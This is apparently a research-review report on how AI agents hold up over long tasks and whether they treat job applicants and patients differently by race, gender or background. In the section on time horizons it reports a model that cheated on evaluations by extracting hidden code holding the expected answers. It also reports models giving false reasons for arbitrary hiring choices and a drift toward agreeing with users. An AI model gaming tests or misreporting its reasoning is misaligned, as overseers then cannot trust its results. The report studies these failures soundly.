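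Models also have a limit on how much text they can take in. When the record approaches that limit, the software may replace the older part with a summary. If the summary leaves out a customer's request not to be phoned at work, the agent can't take it into account for the rest of the task and seems forgetful to the customer.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's own errors worsen its later performance, so they designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a number. In each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total.

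The researchers first tested small and medium-sized models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without intermediate reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though the researchers did not penalise a model for starting from a wrong total.

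To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the past answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length itself reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call "self-conditioning". Their explanation is that a model learns to continue a text in the most probable way, and a series of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more probable.

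The larger models Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they too got worse as the researchers added errors to it.

Reasoning before answering solved the other half of the problem for the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The models didn't refer back to their old answers in their reasoning. Their training had also rewarded correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue patterns in the earlier text.

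Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once. When models reasoned, the most numbers they could add with at least 80% accuracy was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5.

Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in tests more realistic than adding numbers from a list, a task for which an agent that can run code would use code. These tests included the GAIA questions that the Princeton researchers used to measure consistency. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* tested the same Qwen3 models in October 2026, so it doesn't show how the strongest models have changed. Leading models now usually reason before they act, so this kind of decline has probably shrunk a good deal, but that is an inference from the 2025 results.

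### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Customers and managers rarely give all their instructions at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one example, the full problem is how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only when he will be ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages.

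Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, took part in more than 200,000 conversations. Their average performance was 90% when they got complete instructions and 65% when the instructions came in pieces. Some of the largest drops were in writing correct commands for other software, the task closest to an agent's work. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on that task fell from 97.8% to 36.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 95.4% to 33.3%.

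When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. Models seem to do worse mainly because they answer too soon. They guess the missing details, propose a full solution and then keep it when later messages contradict the guess. A person who received only the first snowball message would probably ask how many snowballs the boy needed.

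Most of the loss was in reliability. A model's score in its best runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. Reasoning didn't help this time, as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models. Setting the temperature to zero didn't help either, and GPT-4o still had a gap of about 30 points.

Two messages were enough to cause this problem, so it is different from a gradual decline in performance over a long task. But it has more chances to occur in a long task, because each new instruction may contradict something the agent has already assumed.

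Later researchers disagree about how fundamental the problem is. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, still report drops in accuracy of up to 65%. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to models misreading what the user wants, and argues that making models larger won't fix it on its own. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training a model on its own answers to complete instructions, and concludes that this can largely close the gap. If so, answering too soon reflects how models are trained rather than a limit on their ability. But the models trained this way included small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, and none of the three studies shows how much of the 25-point drop remains in the leading models of late 2026.

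### What a fresh start recovers

Laban and colleagues also tried several ways of repeating the instructions, on four of their six kinds of task.

| How the instructions arrived | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| In pieces | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| In pieces, each message repeating the earlier ones | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| In pieces, with a full restatement at the end | 76.6% | 66.5% |
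| All the pieces in one message, in a new conversation | 90.9% | 84.4% |

The last row is in effect a restart, and it recovers more than 90% of the loss for both models. A full restatement at the end provides the same information but recovers only about half, and it leaves the old conversation, including the model's wrong answers, in the record. Repeating instructions to an agent that has already started is therefore less effective than giving them to a new agent.

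Sinha and colleagues found something similar with the running totals. Removing old turns from the record reduced self-conditioning in models that did not reason, but asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve it.

An agent that starts again needs to know what it has already done, and written notes can help. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* cites an experiment by Pai and Xian in which a model had to carry information through 196 dependent steps. The model lost count of the rounds when the count was only implicit, but not when it wrote the count out each time. Luo and colleagues trained models to keep a short running memory instead of consulting the whole conversation. These models did better than models that relied on the full history, even when both received the full history in the test.

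A company can therefore avoid much of the decline by dividing a long job into short sessions and passing only brief notes from one to the next. The weak point is the notes, because any error in them carries over into later sessions.

### Running a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tested performance during long work by having agents stock and manage a simulated vending machine over roughly two thousand messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent treated its orders as delivered before they arrived, so it failed to stock the machine. It looked for a support team that did not exist, announced that it was closing the business, and then complained about fees "continuing after official business termination".

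This run is poor evidence of fatigue, although it is a famous example of an agent going wrong over time. The agent was already searching for emergency contacts by message 190 of 1,076. It had made a mistaken assumption about a delivery and never corrected it, which explains the collapse better than the length of the work does.

Researchers have since built larger simulations. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), the second version of Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who act against the agent's interests. *AutoVend* (2026) lists others that simulate a supermarket, a cross-border shop and a group of online stores sharing a warehouse.

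These simulations mainly score an agent by how much money it has at the end. That is a sensible measure of business success, but it can't show whether the agent's decisions got worse. *AutoVend* points out that a seller's choices affect stock and cash long afterwards. A bad final balance may therefore come from a mistake in the first week. To test for decline, researchers would have to give the agent the same decision early and late in the year and compare its answers.

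### How long a task can agents finish?

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long a skilled person takes to complete them. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon is not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could divide them among themselves.

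The horizon is much shorter if an employer wants a higher success rate. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

These two figures allow a rough check for fatigue. If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, the formula for long tasks would put its 80% horizon at 44 minutes, which is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of its 50% horizon. A rising error rate would concentrate failures in the longest tasks and raise the 80% horizon above 44 minutes. The actual figure is lower, so the data show no sign of fatigue.

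They don't rule it out, though, because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for the systems as 30-minute tasks. Difficulty therefore rose much less between 3 minutes and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

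Whatever causes the failures, agents now get much further before they fail. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours within three months. METR extended its tests in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks agents can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

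The longest horizons are also the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Cheating can also distort the results. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

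METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work, since they are mainly programming tasks with clear instructions and an automatic score. OpenAI's results on its own research are much weaker. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks in the software that runs the models, so the kind of work matters at least as much as its length.

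Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal figures with forecasts based on METR's chart. The forecasts imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from other test scores, not measured by METR, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a one-week horizon can work unsupervised for a week.

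A claim about task length also means little without a success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with the 46%, because a system that "can" do a task may still often fail at it. A 99% horizon would be the most useful figure for unsupervised work, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

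### People on long work

METR's measurements include people, but they don't show how often people fail. For most tasks, METR paid professionals to attempt the work and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks had no valid measurement, in some cases because too few people had succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. An employer therefore can't tell from a horizon of one week at 50% success whether a person would do better than 50% on the same task.

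People lose track of long work too. They forget what a client said in March and repeat mistakes they made in April. But they sleep, keep notes, ask colleagues and can return to a problem the next day. Restarting an agent with a page of notes has some of the same benefits. The best evidence shows that rested people's performance falls little over an ordinary shift, so an agent has little room to improve on this measure.

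The larger difference is learning. Sinha and colleagues contrast their models, which got worse over a hundred turns, with people, who usually improve with practice. They did not test any people, but METR's comparison also depends on how well people know the work. Its professionals had little background for each task, like new employees, and METR expects someone already familiar with the project to be faster. An agent that starts afresh for every task never gets tired, but it also keeps nothing it learned from earlier tasks unless someone writes down what it should remember.

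## Do models treat people differently by race, gender or background?

An agent that starts afresh for every applicant keeps no record of earlier ones, so a run of bad interviews can't bias it against a group. But its model was trained on human writing, in which certain names, jobs and ways of speaking often appear together. Some audits of older models found that these associations worked against Black applicants. In most newer models, the average racial gap is small or favours Black applicants, but changing an applicant's name still changes many individual decisions.

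### How a name can change a decision

A language model processes an applicant's name as part of the text, along with the job titles and exam results. Suppose that in the model's training text, the name Emily appeared near words such as "university" and "manager" more often than the name Lakisha did. Even without a rule about race, the name Emily would then slightly raise the probability of words that tend to accompany it. At the end of an application, that might move the probability of "yes" from 49% to 51%, which at temperature zero changes the answer from no to yes. If the probability were already 90%, the same shift would not change the answer, so names should matter mainly in close cases.

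The search tools that help to choose which files an agent or a recruiter sees can have the same problem. Many of them use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software then compares a job description **a** with a résumé **b**:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. A name at the top of the résumé changes its vector a little, which may change the résumé's place in the ranking.

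A paired-name audit isolates the effect of the name, because nothing else differs between the two applications. But a name can suggest age or region as well as race, so the audit can't show which association caused any difference in treatment.

### Three embedding models in 2024

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models built on the small language model Mistral 7B: E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. The study added names to 554 résumés and used the models to rank them against 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, from chief executive to secondary school teacher. Every applicant had the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans, so only the first name signalled race or gender.

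The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%. Black men did worst, and in some comparisons the models preferred the other group to them in every test.

On average, these models gave résumés from the right occupation a similarity score only 0.0437 higher than résumés from the wrong one. Even a small change in score due to a name can therefore reorder applicants with the same qualifications.

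The 85.1% is the share of tests in which the researchers could detect a preference, however large or small. It doesn't measure the size of the bias. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the same data to measure that in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, applying a rule of thumb for adverse impact. In US employment law, adverse impact means that one group's selection rate is substantially lower than that of the most-selected group. Under the rule, a rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate suggests discrimination.

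When GritLM ranked white and Black men, the ratio averaged 0.763 but ranged from 0.042 to 1 across individual rankings. It fell below 0.8 in 55% of the rankings, but only 21% counted as discriminatory under a threshold of 0.666, which the researchers based on statistical significance. The ratio always divides the lower rate by the higher one, so these percentages may include rankings in which Black men did better.

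The choice of names had a large effect too. In one set, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black names, to reflect the American population. Matching the names' frequencies in a different way could change which group the models favoured in most tests. Part of the apparent racial bias may therefore have been a preference for familiar names. Such a preference would still disadvantage applicants with unfamiliar names, but it makes the 85.1% a poor estimate of the effect of race alone.

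### Fourteen models take the same test

Gao and colleagues tested models that read an application and make a decision, unlike embedding models, which only measure how well two texts match. They used the design of the large American experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. For each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, they wrote four pairs of fictitious applicants, giving 24,024 pairs. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model had to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a telephone interview. Each model assessed one applicant at a time, with the temperature set to zero.

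Only pairs with two different decisions affect the callback gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, advanced only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. Its callback gap was therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

in favour of white names, compared with the 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues cite for large American employers. GPT-3.5 Turbo advanced 91% of all applicants, so a gap of two points looks small. But it also means that the model rejected Black-named applicants about a quarter more often than white-named ones.

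None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured white or male names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female names.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Race pairs with different decisions | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
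| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.16 | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | 6.9% | not reported |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
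| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

The four smallest race gaps, from 0.14 to 0.35 points, could be due to chance. The gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are borderline and are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other seven models clearly favoured Black names. Most of the later models also favoured women, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini had no measurable gender gap.

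All 14 models would pass the 80% rule on race, but one, Claude 3 Haiku, would narrowly fail it on gender. It advanced 25% of applicants overall, and its gender gap of 5.8 points implies rates of about 22% for men and 28% for women, a ratio of 0.79.

Gao and colleagues describe the results as a reversal between generations of models, and think changes in alignment training are the likely cause. The evidence for the later models is strong, but the comparison includes only one earlier model. An earlier study by Veldanda and colleagues (2023) found no detectable racial or gender bias in a small number of models. Gao and colleagues fairly criticise it for using real résumés that differed in more than the name, but that criticism doesn't settle whether other models from 2023 behaved like GPT-3.5 Turbo.

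### What an average hides

Names can affect a model's decisions even when the callback gap is zero, because decisions favoring each group can cancel out. Llama 3.1 8B made different decisions about two otherwise identical applicants in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. It advanced only the Black-named applicant in 2,183 of them and only the white-named applicant in 1,460. The callback gap of 3.01 points is the difference between these two figures as a share of all pairs, so it doesn't show how often the model favored the white-named applicant.

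GPT-5.4-mini is the clearest example. It advanced only the white-named applicant in 871 pairs and only the Black-named one in 904, so the gap almost vanished although the decisions differed in 1,775 pairs. If race had no effect, the differing pairs would split like coin tosses, and the typical difference between the two counts would be about the square root of their total:

√1,775 ≈ 42

For GPT-5.4-mini, the actual difference was 33, which is well within chance. The model therefore showed no sign of favouring either race on average, though a gap of up to about half a point in favour of Black names is within the margin of error. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the actual difference was 510, compared with a typical difference of 37 by chance.

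How much this affects applicants depends on how selective the model is. GPT-OSS 120B advanced only about 13% of applicants to interview, and its decisions differed in 2,803 pairs. These figures imply that in about six in ten of the pairs where at least one applicant got an interview, only one did, even though both had identical qualifications.

But these totals overstate the effect of the names. Gao and colleagues did not submit any application twice with the same name, and a model can change its answer between identical requests even at temperature zero. Some of the 1,775 differences may be noise. Others may be specific to one name and would not have appeared with another name from the same group. Without repeated requests as a control, we can't tell how many decisions changed because of the name.

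The experiment was also limited to one set of instructions and entry-level jobs. The researchers turned off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning. Most of the models were small or inexpensive versions, and the experiment did not include the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models had to answer in one word, whereas an agent might search for more information, compare applicants and write a report before it decides.

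### Choosing between equals

Employers often have to choose between applicants with similar qualifications. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise the better of two applicants, and what they do when neither is better.

Researchers at Princeton University started with 186 job descriptions and, for each, generated a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements. They made a stronger or weaker version by adding or removing one to three relevant qualifications. For equal pairs, they reworded the résumé without changing the qualifications and added signals of race and gender. Some signals were names and others were explicit, such as an award from an association of Black professionals. Nine models then chose the better applicant or declined to choose.

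The strongest models usually recognised the better applicant. Averaged over all pairs of unequally qualified applicants, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 96% of the time. When the applicants differed by a single qualification, its accuracy was 87% or 93%, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-5's was 83% or 90%, and Llama 3.3 70B's was only 44% or 50%. Most models' mistakes were refusals to choose, and a company could pass those cases to a person. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which chose the weaker applicant in about two thirds of its errors.

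When two applicants were equally qualified, the right answer was to decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined in 99% of pairs, GPT-5 in 98% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 95%. Gemma 3 12B declined in only 37% and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. Models that chose an applicant sometimes gave a false reason, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés were formatted similarly. An employer reading that explanation would not learn that the choice was arbitrary.

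Race and gender mattered mainly when the two applicants were equally qualified. When one was better qualified, models overrated applicants from all the groups at similar rates. In equal pairs with explicit signals of race and gender, models wrongly preferred a white man 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. When models had to choose an applicant, most chose white men least often. GPT-5's choices were nearly even, but Claude Sonnet 4's were not, although it was the most accurate model on unequal pairs. For one sales job that required German, the differences shrank or reversed.

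In these experiments, signals of group membership break ties, much as the order of the files does. That helps explain why tests that force a choice can produce very large gaps. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave several mid-sized open models 332,044 real job advertisements and asked whether to interview a man or an equally qualified woman. An unbiased model would choose the woman about half the time. Ministral chose her in 1.4% of cases and Gemma in 87.3%. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs.

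These percentages are not comparable with the callback gaps in Gao and colleagues' test, which were all below six points. A slight preference changes only the borderline decisions when a model assesses applicants one at a time, but it can settle nearly every decision when the model must choose between two equal applicants, because all of those decisions are borderline. An employer that wants to know its own risk should therefore test the agent on the task it will do, whether that is scoring applicants individually or choosing between them.

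Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, also had models compare applicants directly, and found that they chose women more often than men in every occupation, although the result for carpenters could have been due to chance. Larger models were no less biased than smaller ones, and neither were reasoning models, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. This is not surprising, because better reasoning gives no obvious way to choose between two applicants with the same qualifications.

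Race and gender can also interact. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found no later model that favoured white names. But their measure of the race gap combines men and women, so it could miss a penalty for Black men if Black women gained as much. The two studies also used different models and tasks, and either difference might explain the conflict.

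### Opposite gaps in different jobs

An average can also hide differences between occupations. Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan tested this in a large experiment, published as *Automating inequality?* in the journal PNAS on November 16, 2026. The experiment covered both résumé writing and screening, since one language model may now write an applicant's résumé and another may screen it.

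According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models each wrote 60 résumés for each of 98 occupations, 35,280 in total, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. The researchers then removed direct references to gender and trained a program to predict it from the remaining text. The program was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance, so the models had evidently described men and women differently, and deleting the name from such a résumé would not reliably hide the applicant's gender.

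At the screening stage, the average gap between men's and women's scores was close to zero. But women got lower scores in some occupations where most workers are men, and higher scores in some where most are women. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, notes that the scores differed by about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. The gap in recommended pay averaged 1.6%, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000, which is far smaller than the real pay gap.

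Small differences in scores can still affect who gets an interview. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely than a man to pass the first screening. This gap is larger than any of the racial gaps in Gao and colleagues' test. Averaging all 98 occupations would have hidden it, just as averaging all American employers hides the companies that favour men and those that favour women.

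A study of the Mexican labour market supports the finding. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) had a language model score more than 14,000 fictitious CVs in six types of occupation, changing only the applicant's name and stated gender. Women's CVs for truck-driving jobs scored higher when they were changed to men's, and men's CVs for nursing or primary school teaching scored higher when they were changed to women's.

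Carrasco Farré suggests that the opposite gaps explain why earlier studies disagreed, since a test with many male-dominated jobs would show a bias against women and one with many female-dominated jobs would show a bias against men. This probably explains only some of the disagreement, because the models Rozado tested preferred women even in male-dominated jobs. The Bocconi researchers' own results varied from model to model, and stating an applicant's gender did not always have the same effect as implying it with a name.

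The Bocconi experiment was well designed, and the researchers preregistered it in May 2024 in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024). Because publication took a long time, some of the six models may now be old. The researchers used résumés in English, with the United States as the reference labour market, and did not follow any real hiring decisions.

They also found that more specific information about an applicant's education and experience reduced some of the differences in the generated résumés. This makes sense, because a model given little information about an applicant has to fill in the rest with typical details. Walsh, writing for UC Berkeley, reports a similar result for age. When ChatGPT generated nearly 40,000 résumés, it made the women 1.6 years younger on average than the men and gave them less work experience. It also rated older men as better qualified. An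 applicant who lets a model fill in missing details may therefore be at a disadvantage before any employer reads the application.

### When the groups are not identical on paper

Paired-name audits compare applications that differ only in the name, but real groups of applicants also differ in schooling, careers and home addresses. Two groups may get different average scores because their qualifications differ, because the model reacts to signs of group membership, or both. Under American employment law, an employer can defend a disparity that comes from job-related requirements, but not one that comes from using names or addresses as proxies for race.

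Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, built a set of 60,800 fictitious résumés for five occupations in which age, race, gender, education, experience, name and home state occur together roughly as they do in the American population. This allows them to split the total effect of belonging to a group:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through names and addresses

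Suppose the women who apply for a job have more experience than the men, which adds three points to their average score, but the model takes off three points for female names. The average scores would be equal, so comparing them would not reveal the penalty. A paired-name audit would reveal it, but would miss any disadvantage that came from differences in qualifications, because the paired applications have identical qualifications.

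Yu and colleagues tested four language models and four models that also process images, and found five patterns of discrimination that comparisons of overall outcomes did not detect. Their method requires deciding in advance which details are legitimate to consider. They count years of experience as a job-related qualification, for instance, but someone may have less experience because earlier employers discriminated against them.

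Some signals, such as the way a person writes, are harder to separate from the content of an application. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models including GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. The texts did not mention race. The researchers asked the models to describe the speakers and make decisions about them.

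The models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in invented criminal cases. In invented murder trials, they chose the death penalty for about 28% of these speakers, compared with 23% of speakers of standard English. The same models described African Americans much more favourably when asked about them directly. A test that only stated people's race would therefore have missed the prejudice.

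The models are now old, and the decisions were artificial, since no court sentences a defendant on the basis of one remark. The result is useful today mainly as a warning about how to test for bias. An agent that handles customer complaints or interviews applicants receives a lot of text in people's own words. If a company tests the agent only by changing names, it won't learn how the agent responds to dialect.

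### Patients with the same symptoms

Extra interviews benefit a group of job applicants, but extra medical attention can harm patients who do not need it. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions with the same symptoms. One did not describe the patient's background, and each of the others added a label, such as Black, homeless or high-income.

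The researchers collected more than 1.7 million answers and compared them with doctors' recommendations and with each model's answer to the unlabelled case. Models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as the case justified. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and often recommended only basic tests or none for low- and middle-income patients.

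Unlike a callback gap, these errors run in both directions, because some patients would have undergone unnecessary procedures and others would have missed a useful scan. The design is also stronger than a comparison of two groups, because the control version shows which group's treatment changed.

The labels were more conspicuous than a name on a résumé, and a model might treat an explicit label as a hint that it is relevant. Sometimes it is, since a doctor may reasonably ask a homeless patient about shelter, but the researchers found that neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines supported differences this large. Doctors provided the baseline for appropriate treatment, but the study did not test whether doctors who saw the same labels would also have changed their recommendations.

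### Learning a new stereotype

An experiment by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago suggests that models can form stereotypes of their own while they work. The biases described above could all come from associations in the text that models learned from, and better training data might eventually remove those. It might not prevent the stereotypes that models form on their own.

Sky TG24's *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro* (2026) describes the experiment, a simulated hiring game with applicants from invented ethnic groups that the models could not have learned about from human writing. As the models gained experience in the game, they still began to sort the groups into different kinds of job, and did so more strongly than human participants.

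This can happen without any real difference between the groups, because an employer sees results only for the people it hires. Suppose workers from two groups are equally good and each succeeds at a job 80% of the time. An agent hires one person from each group, and from then on always hires from the group with the better record. The chance that one of the first two workers succeeds and the other fails is

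2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

If that happens, the group whose worker failed has a success rate of 0%. The other group already has one success, so its rate can never fall to 0%, and the agent never hires from the unlucky group again. In about a third of cases, the agent excludes a group this way after one failure.

The agent's records would then seem to justify its choice. After a year, they might contain hundreds of successful hires from one group, a single failure from the other, and no evidence that the excluded workers would have done equally well. The agent could discover its mistake only by hiring from the excluded group again, which its own rule prevents. People can make the same mistake, but in this game they divided the groups less sharply than the models did.

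A paired-name audit done before the agent starts work can't detect such a stereotype, because the stereotype hasn't formed yet. The risk comes from letting the agent keep notes on how earlier hires turned out, which is also how it would learn to do the job better. An agent that treats every application separately can't form a stereotype this way.

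## What alignment training changes

Alignment training has removed most open prejudice from models' direct answers, but its effect on their decisions is weaker and harder to predict. The chatbots and hiring models in the recent audits had already had this training, and changing an applicant's name still changed some of their decisions. The training has also made models more likely to agree with the user, which is a form of inconsistency.

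### How the training works

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of alignment training, which usually follow once a model has learned from text. In the first, the model learns to imitate selected examples of good answers to instructions. In the second, people compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Some developers also use another model to judge answers against written principles.

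In one common version of the second stage, the developer fits a reward *r* to each answer so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

and then adjusts the model to produce answers with high rewards. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one agrees with the user and raters choose it 55% of the time. Its reward is then higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. That is a small difference, but the model can gain it by agreeing with users in any conversation.

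The raters see only a sample of situations. If they reward a model for refusing to guess which of two strangers is a thief, the model may learn to refuse such questions. Race could still influence how it ranks job applicants, a task in which nobody mentions race and the model has to give an answer.

### Less prejudice in direct answers

Alignment training has worked well on direct questions. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard test with questions such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, had not worked hard enough to keep their job. The question did not contain enough information to tell, and GPT-4 correctly said so in 98% of such cases.

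*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training, which is better evidence of the training's effect than a comparison of different products. When asked how far it agreed with statements linking "black" with guilt, weapons or bad qualities, the model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time before training and 8.1% after. The first figure is near 50%, so it may partly reflect the unaligned model answering at random. The training was less effective in the smaller Llama 3 8B, which still gave biased answers 61.1% of the time afterwards.

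Agents have also become better at following rules, according to the Princeton reliability tests. However, those tests compared successive products, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from alignment training.

Improvement on one fault doesn't carry over to others. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The models correctly answered that they could not tell on 83% to 91% of ambiguous questions about social groups. But they chose the first option on 77% to 79% of opinion questions, compared with 37% expected by chance.

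### Indirect tests

People who reject a stereotype when asked about it may still act on it. Psychologists try to detect this with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words by pressing one of two keys. If they are faster when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than with "unpleasant", they presumably associate flowers with pleasant things. Researchers disagree about whether the test measures personal attitudes or only which words people often encounter together.

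Bai and colleagues adapted it for language models. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels after each. The score is

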